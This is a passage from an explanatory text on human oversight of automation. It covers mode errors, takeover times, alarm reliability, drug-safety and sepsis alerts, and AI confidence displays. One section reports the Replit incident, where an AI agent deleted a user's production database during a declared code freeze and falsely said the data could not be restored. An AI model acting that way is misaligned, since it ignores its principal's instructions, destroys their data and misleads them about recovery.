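| Driver pushes the lever up | High | Medium | Error state |

If the driver had pushed the lever at the start, both diagrams would have moved to medium and the flaw would not have appeared. A few test drives could miss it, so the method checks every reachable pair. The manual could truthfully say that a push from low gives "medium or high", but the driver still could not predict which. Even if the display showed "high" straight after the push, the driver would see it only after the vehicle had changed gear.

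A better display would split low into two indications, one for level 3 and one for levels 1 and 2, which can share an indication because they lead to the same next gear. Heymann and Degani want the simplest display that is still correct, because showing every internal condition would pass the test but overwhelm the driver.

The same comparison reveals the problem at San Francisco, where the captain expected the autothrottle to keep controlling speed after he pulled the throttles back, but that action led to hold mode. Air Inter's display might well have passed the test, however, because the decimal point and label did distinguish the two modes. The test checks what information the operator receives, not how easily a tired person can read it. It also assumes that operators have learned what the manual describes, and Mauro and colleagues' results show that this assumption can be unsafe.

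### What the US rule requires

Paragraph (i) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, part of the rule that followed Nagoya, requires a means of showing the crew four things:

- the current mode;
- any *armed* mode, meaning one that is waiting to take effect when some condition is met;
- *transitions* from one mode to another;
- *reversions*, in which the system drops back to another mode, often by itself.

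Both pilots must be able to see the indications in any lighting they can expect. Manufacturers must not rely on the position of a selector switch to indicate the mode, because a switch shows only what the pilot last selected. It does not move when the automation changes mode by itself, and it may show a mode that never engaged because a condition was not met. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, eight of the 20 pilots selected the approach mode without first lowering the target altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

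Asiana's 777 displayed its current mode, but that was not enough to prevent the accident. The paragraph's broader duty to minimise crew error and confusion is more useful, although it is much harder to check than whether a screen shows the mode.

### The Replit code freeze

Replit runs an online service whose AI agent writes and operates software for its users. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application when the agent deleted his production database, the live copy the application relied on. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

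Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's account: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later restored it.

Software teams often enforce a freeze through the system that stores their code, which then rejects any changes. Lemkin's freeze was only text in a conversation. In Heymann and Degani's terms, his picture of the system included a "frozen" condition in which the agent could not alter the database, but the machine had no such condition. The two differed from the moment he declared the freeze, well before the deletion. This was an unusual mode error because Lemkin was relying on a mode that did not exist. The agent can fairly be blamed for ignoring an instruction, but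 that does not explain why it still had access to delete live data.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and started work on a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. Masad also said the agent would search Replit's documentation, and pointed out that users could restore a whole project with one click.

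Separating the databases is the stronger protection because it does not depend on the user choosing the right mode. The planning mode that Replit later released is closer to what Lemkin thought he had. It works as a freeze only if the software blocks the agent from making changes, since otherwise it is another instruction the agent can disregard.

### Permission rules that change with the mode

The same permission rule can have different effects in different modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users can write standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. In *auto mode*, an automated check, described in a later section, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that this mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python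 program. Otherwise the agent could bypass the check entirely. The suspended rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

| Command | With manual approval | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a narrow rule, such as permission to run one particular test | Runs without asking | Runs without the automated check |
| Covered by a broad rule, such as permission to run any Python program | Runs without asking | Goes to the automated check |
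| Covered by no rule | The user decides | Goes to the automated check |

The broad rule makes manual approval less cautious than auto mode for the commands it covers. Suppose a user has worked in auto mode for weeks and now needs to make a delicate change to a live system. Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes of this kind, so the user switches to manual approval and expects to see every command. But the switch also restores the old rule, so a Python program that deletes files can run with neither the automated check nor a prompt.

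This mode error could affect many users. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad. The advantage of keeping the rules is that a user who tries auto mode for an afternoon does not lose settings built up over months. Anthropic could keep them and still reduce the risk by listing the broad rules before they take effect again and asking the user to confirm them.

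Claude Code also changes mode without the user's command. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the software falls back to manual approvals, which is a reversion in the aviation sense. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether broad rules also return at that point. If they do, the agent would face fewer checks on some commands just after the software had blocked it repeatedly. Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has also started new sessions in auto mode, with a notice in the product, for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen a default, so some people now begin in a mode they did not select.

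A settings file has the same weakness as the selector switch that aviation regulators rejected. It records what the user asked for but does not show which of its rules are in force. Claude Code would come closer to the aviation standard if it displayed the active rules next to the mode name and announced any change it made to either.

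## Taking over from automation

An operator may choose to take over a running task, but often the automation starts the takeover, by reaching a limit or failing while the operator is doing something else. For a driver, a takeover has five stages:

1. notice the request, or notice the problem if there is no request;
2. look at the road, the mirrors and the instruments;
3. understand the situation and decide what to do;
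4. act, after moving hands and feet back to the controls;
5. regain stable control.

Most published takeover times end at the fourth stage, when the driver first brakes or steers. They can make a takeover look better than it was, because a startled driver may brake before looking properly and may steer badly for some time afterwards.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes takeovers harder. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, including failures they did not foresee. The operator then has to do the hardest part of the job with little practice.

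"Ironies of Automation" (1983) takes its main examples from chemical plants and similar industrial processes. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, the plant is probably also malfunctioning, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

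Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process's current state. An operator who has only been monitoring has very little of that knowledge when they suddenly have to decide what to do.

Asking the operator to watch more carefully does not solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation may even hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

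Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly the process can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can use well-practised responses to "buy time" while they work out what is wrong. She also recommended regular manual control or simulator practice. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they rarely intervene.

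Bainbridge bases her argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit also comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, so it applies better to a quiet control room than to a busy street. However, two later accidents closely fit her account.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the limit that normally prevents a stall. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested.

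The aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot who took control pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were wrong for a minute at most, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

By the usual measure this was a fast takeover, because the co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls. The crew failed at the third stage, understanding, and the aircraft gave them little help. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the reading, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

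Airlines already had a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings that would have given the crew time to look for the fault. It involves setting a known pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft flying safely. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in this procedure or in manual flying at high altitude. Their final report in 2012 criticised the crew's actions, the training, the cockpit displays and the behaviour of the stall warning.

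### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms kept it from braking for one second. It alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

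Vasquez therefore had to notice the problem herself, but she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while a television programme streamed on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing nothing effective about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and had switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's own software was driving.

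Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for using her phone, but Uber was in a better position to prevent the crash because it had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that rarely required intervention. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the footage. A later section covers disputes over how cars should monitor drivers.

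### How quickly drivers respond

Engineers divide automated driving into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching, as Vasquez was supposed to. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on takeovers at Level 2 and above, combining 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

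To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver has more time before the automation reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| The driver's eyes were closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
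| There is other traffic* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| The driver is doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The driver can anticipate the request* | 0.54 seconds faster |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers with more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time does not mean they could not have responded sooner. The delay from holding a phone is easier to interpret, because the driver has to put it down before steering. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently. They found no clear effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

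The 2.72-second average is probably too optimistic for a driver's first real takeover. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions, and practice makes people faster. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted, because they had no takeover time to report, although these are the people who most worry safety engineers. Nor do the averages measure how well people drove. Several studies found that drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

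Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take over in a simulator at their own pace, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. Reading made their responses slower and more variable. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeover times and reports the researchers' advice to design for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. This is good advice because a system that allows just enough time for the average driver fails many slower ones. But the drivers were free to wait, so the 25.7 seconds doesn't show how long the slowest would need in an emergency.

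### Regaining stable control

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied what happens after the driver takes over. Participants sat in a motion simulator while an automated car drove along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. In both cases, the driver had control for one minute before the automation could resume.

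Merat and colleagues found that drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds after taking over from automation. The number of corrections then rose sharply and became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers whose automation had switched off because they were looking away also had more wandering gaze in the minute after taking over. The researchers concluded that drivers need about 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control.

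This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The researchers compared each five-second interval with the others in the same minute, not with the steering of people who had driven manually throughout. Judging by the statistics they report, the steering results rest on only 20 to 24 people. A car on a gently curving motorway also needs little correction at first if the automation has left it in the middle of its lane. Still, the study shows that steering can keep changing long after the driver first touches the wheel, which a takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not capture.

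### From simulators to roads

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) directly compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 in a Tesla Model S on English motorways. Both groups heard the same spoken request, "please resume control", and knew to respond only when they felt it was safe.

| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
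|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Fastest | 1.97 seconds | 1.21 seconds |
| Slowest | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |

People may well respond faster when the danger is real, but the two groups also had different controls. Drivers in the simulator had to press a touchscreen button, while the Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training and sat beside a safety driver.

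Eriksson and colleagues also reported strong correlations between simulator and road times, and took them as evidence that simulators correctly show which conditions make drivers faster or slower. The correlations are weak evidence for this because the researchers sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. This procedure can show that the two sets are spread out in a similar way, but not that a phone or a newspaper would delay drivers as much on a road as in a simulator. The study also didn't vary what drivers were doing on the motorway.

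For now, simulator results are more useful for ranking conditions than for setting an exact takeover time. Holding a phone very likely slows a takeover on a real road, since the driver's hands have to travel as far as they do in a simulator. But even the motorway times may be shorter than ordinary owners would need, because the volunteers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds and had no chance to lose track of the traffic. According to figures that Eriksson and colleagues cite, Google's professional test drivers needed an average of only 0.84 seconds over 272 events.

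### UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to choose a number anyway. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars that drive themselves in their lane on motorways and similar roads. It sets out this sequence:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over. If it can plan for the event, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before that point if the driver does not respond.
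2. The car keeps driving and makes the demand more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*. It must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand, unless it has a severe fault.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while it does so.

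At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 36.1 metres a second and covers about 361 metres in the ten seconds. If nobody responds, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, for a total of about 524 metres. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the total is only about 200 metres. (The car may slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten these distances.)

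The regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that leave no time to think. So the driver does not need to react within 361 metres to an obstacle that appears suddenly. The ten seconds are for problems the car can handle for a little longer, such as fading lane markings.

Ten seconds is ample for most drivers to make their first input, and a car that begins to stop by itself protects those who are too slow or have fainted. The regulation deals less well with the later stages of a takeover. If a driver responds by gripping the wheel, the car must check that they are attentive, for example from where they are looking, before the automation switches off. But it can't check that they have understood the traffic. If Merat and colleagues are right, a driver who takes over after eight seconds could still be steering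 unsteadily half a minute later. The regulation lets manufacturers fade out some corrective steering after a takeover, which could help, but does not require it.

A stopped car can also be dangerous. The first version of the regulation, which took effect in January 2021, had the car stop in its lane. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, including during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, so a car can try to reach the hard shoulder.

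Few carmakers have used these rules. Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz received the first German approval that December. BMW followed in 2024. At the end of that year, Germany approved a Mercedes system for speeds up to 95 km/h, well below the permitted maximum. In early 2026, Mercedes left the feature out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because it was expensive and few customers wanted it. Outside the UN system, China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for speeds up to 50 km/h and the other for up to 80 km/h, both on specified roads.

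Newer UN rules address systems that are less or more automated than those covered by Regulation 157. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, deals with Level 2 systems, whose drivers must keep watching. The same UN forum has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, with a vote planned for June 2026. It would also cover driverless cars and require manufacturers to present a structured argument that the system is safe and to monitor it after sale.

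Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses who is to blame when a takeover goes wrong. A person in an authorised self-driving car is generally not liable for how the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again once the period for answering a transition demand ends. The law therefore assumes that a driver who has had enough warning can take over, so the length of the warning affects liability as well as safety.

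### Removing the human fallback

If people monitor badly and take over slowly, a developer could stop relying on them. Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, did this after letting employees use a system that needed a driver as backup. In 2017, its chief executive said cameras had filmed the employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at motorway speeds. The company gave up on that product and developed cars that reach a safe state without help. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

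A driverless car can still respond unsafely in an emergency. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would very probably have checked where she was before moving. Cruise's software had misinterpreted the collision and treated pulling over as the safe response.

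The company may also still depend on remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Some were waiting for confirmation from remote staff, who had received too many requests at once. A remote worker must go through the same stages as a driver, using only the camera views.

Despite these cases, developers should remove the driver as a fallback where the car can reliably reach a safe state by itself. A person who has been asleep or watching a film is a poor safeguard against a failure that develops in two seconds. The argument is weaker for aircraft, which cannot stop and wait for help, so their crews need the practice that the pilots of Air France 447 lacked. As a compromise, Regulation 157 requires the car to prompt the driver to take over first, but also to handle the situation itself if the driver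 does not respond. This is much safer than the arrangement in Tempe, where the system depended on a person it did not prompt to take over.

### Taking over an AI agent's half-finished task

An operator who takes over from an AI agent usually has more time than a driver who takes over from an automated car, because many tasks can wait while the operator reads. But the driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, whereas an agent's work may be spread across bank and email accounts and several files, so the operator can't see it all at a glance.

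Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices and the operator takes over after it has dealt with 22. The operator needs three kinds of information:

| Information | Example | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | A supplier changed its bank details this morning | The operator pays the old account |
| Actions taken | 21 payments went through, and one went out but the bank has not confirmed it | The operator pays the same invoice twice |
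| Actions pending | The agent has scheduled three more payments for midnight | The operator pays them now, and the bank pays them again |

When an operator takes over from an agent that makes payments, the hardest case is a payment that has been sent but not confirmed. The agent cannot truthfully report it as paid or unpaid, so a handover that lists tasks only as "done" or "to do" will mislead the operator. A third label, such as "sent, check with the bank", would prevent the mistake. Scheduled payments also limit how long the operator can safely spend reading the handover, unless taking over suspends them.

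A full log contains much of what an operator needs to take over, but the operator may have to read hundreds of lines to find it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* examined 22 agent systems and found that some display the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step. It warns that too little detail undermines oversight, that too much overwhelms the user, and that an agent's stated reasoning may not match how it reached a decision. The record of actions shown at a takeover should therefore come from the systems that carried them out. For example, payments should come from the bank's list, and the agent's own summary should only help the operator find the right entry.

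If the operator later hands the task back, the agent needs to be told what the operator did, but privacy protections can withhold this information. For example, OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent stop taking their regular screenshots in a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as banks. If the person pays an invoice during that time, the agent may have no record of the payment and could pay it again. The agent should check the account before it continues.

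Researchers have begun to test shared tasks of this kind. CowPilot, a browser agent evaluated in 2025, lets a person pause it, take over and hand control back. On five websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of the tasks, with people performing only about 15% of the steps. This is encouraging, but the success rate does not measure how long people needed to work out what the agent had already done. An experiment could measure that by stopping an agent at an awkward point, such as just after it has sent a payment and before the bank confirms it, and recording how long the person takes to choose the correct next step and how many actions they repeat or miss.

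## Feedback to the operator and from the operator

Operators have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct a system. To fix the cause, developers then need to know what operators had to correct.

Machines can inform their operators through alarms, continuous displays and force felt through the controls. An alarm interrupts whatever the operator is doing, which suits rare, urgent events. A continuous display, such as a speedometer or a confidence score, shows a problem developing before it becomes urgent, but only if the operator looks at it. Force felt through the controls reaches people whose eyes are elsewhere, and it acts on the hand or foot that has to respond. In a 2008 simulator study, Mulder and colleagues made the accelerator stiffer as the car got closer to the one ahead. Drivers kept their distance at least as well as before, with less pedal movement. However, a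 stiff pedal can't convey much detail.

Explanations take the longest to absorb and help most when the right response depends on the cause. Herrmann gives the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. If the cause is a dirty camera, the driver can clean it. If the manufacturer did not design the car to recognise such places, the driver will have to step in every time.

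### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Even a very accurate alarm is usually wrong if the event is rare. Suppose an alarm has 99% *sensitivity*, meaning that it sounds in 99% of the cases where the event is present. It also has a 1% *false-alarm rate*, so it sounds in 1% of the cases where the event is absent. If the event is present in 1 case in 1,000, then out of 100,000 cases:

- 100 have the event, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them;
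- 99,900 do not, and the alarm sounds in 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of cases with the event, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate:

*Share of alarms that are right = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)*

| How common the event is | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
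| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the 9% share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%, but designers usually cut false alarms by raising the threshold, which also makes the alarm miss more real events.

People adjust to unreliable alarms, but not always sensibly. In experiments that Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are real will miss about three quarters of the real events.

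An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be worth having if checking it takes little effort. A nurse who looks at 11 patients for a minute each and finds one with a dangerous infection has spent the time well. Calling an emergency team to all 11 would be much harder to justify.

### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, which warn of allergies, wrong doses or drugs that interact. Recent figures are similar. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed that has not been peer reviewed, covers 44 studies and reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts.

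A doctor may have good reason to override an alert because the patient has tolerated the combination before, no better drug exists, or the allergy record is wrong, so these rates do not show that doctors are careless. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, patients suffered harm from a drug after 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts. Of the two studies that also judged whether the harm was preventable, one found preventable harm in 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

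But some overrides are mistakes, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, researchers classed anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides as inappropriate, a range so wide that they were probably applying different standards. Only five studies examined patient outcomes. Still, a warning that doctors usually dismiss can be useful. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a large US evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with such support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

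An alert aimed at fewer patients can have a lower override rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Of these overrides, 845 involved patients who had already taken a drug of this type. For the other patients, doctors overrode about 4% of the alerts. The override rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where doctors routinely prescribe these painkillers.

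The effort an alert demands also matters. At a specialist hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. Part of the difference may arise because pharmacists can reserve mandatory alerts for the most dangerous prescriptions. Making every alert mandatory would be a mistake. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe a system in which doctors could not override penicillin allergy alerts, even though allergy records are often incomplete or only partly correct.

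### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the medical-records software company Epic Systems released a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Its *area under the curve*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5. The model produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

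The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the total, whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Even correct alarms are a nuisance when they are mostly about problems doctors have already noticed.

Epic disputed the study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives the company's own range as 0.76 to 0.83. The results differ partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The meta-analysis pooled independent tests covering more than 900,000 cases and arrived at 0.65, which supports the critics.

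Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new definition of sepsis and the option for each hospital system to retrain the model on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient encounters. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, they found:

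| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This is an improvement, but most flagged patients still did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases also varied from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

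Hospitals often *mute* alerts, so that after one alert about a patient, no more appear for some hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that muting also made the model perform much worse. They tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged by whether it ever flagged the right patients, the model scored 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. Judged prediction by prediction, which is closer to what a clinician sees, it scored 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Adding an eight-hour mute reduced the score to 0.53, little better than guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced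 later correct ones.

The two findings are compatible, because a mute can reduce the number of alerts while hiding the most useful ones. Its effect on patients depends on what staff do after the first alert. They may not need a later alert if they are already watching the patient closely, but if they dismissed the first one and moved on, the mute removes their second chance to respond. A mute that ended early when the score rose sharply might reduce this risk, but neither study tested one.

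### Displays that changed how people drove

A continuous display can prepare an operator for a failure before an alarm would sound. Seppelt and Lee tested this in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (2007). Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but its braking force is limited. Their display combined the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision in one shape that changed as the system approached its limits.

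In simulated traffic, drivers with the display more often switched the cruise control off before it reached its limits. They also braked faster and more consistently when the car ahead slowed too sharply for the system, and none of them crashed. Seppelt and Lee concluded that continuous information was a promising alternative to warning drivers only when a crash is imminent.

Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could drive itself. On average, that group took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was appropriate because it would soon need them to take over.

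These drivers could safely look away because the display was right. A display of uncertainty protects people only from the problems the system can detect in itself. The car that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe kept changing its classification of her, and a display based on a similar misjudgement could have reassured the operator until it was too late.

### Confidence and explanations in AI tools

AI tools can display a confidence score, such as "80% sure". The score is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers with that score are right. But even a calibrated score can mislead people about their own judgement. In an experiment with 270 people, Li and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence. The effect lasted after the AI was gone. It was weaker when participants learned straight away whether each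 decision was correct.

Explanations can also increase trust without improving judgement. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read a language model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, using less certain language for answers with low confidence.

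Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure, along with diagnoses from an AI model. They had deliberately biased some of the models, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some of the diagnoses came with explanations, which highlighted areas of a chest X-ray and could have revealed that a model was relying on something irrelevant.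 Biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An explanation seems to help most when it gives people something they can check for themselves. Readers can open a cited source, though it may be wrong. A fluent argument from the model that produced the answer mainly gives them another reason to agree. If an AI agent explains that it paid an invoice because the supplier was genuine, a link to the supplier's record helps the operator more than further reasoning.

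### What operators send back

Operators give developers three main kinds of feedback. A rating records whether the operator liked a result. A correction shows what they wanted instead. A logged override records that they rejected what the system did, but often not why.

Developers can add operators' corrections to a model's training examples and turn ratings into a *reward signal*, a score the model is trained to increase. A log of overrides is most useful for redesign, because it shows which rules operators reject most often.

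The reasons for overrides matter more than the number of overrides. Van der Sijs and colleagues recommended asking doctors for a reason, partly so that the system could stop repeating an alert about a risk the doctor had already considered for that patient. But doctors in a hurry write little, and according to O'Sullivan and colleagues, the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", show little about whether the doctor was tired of alerts. Sometimes the alert's trigger is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert for hospital admissions that appeared by accident when a doctor outside the hospital opened the patient's record.

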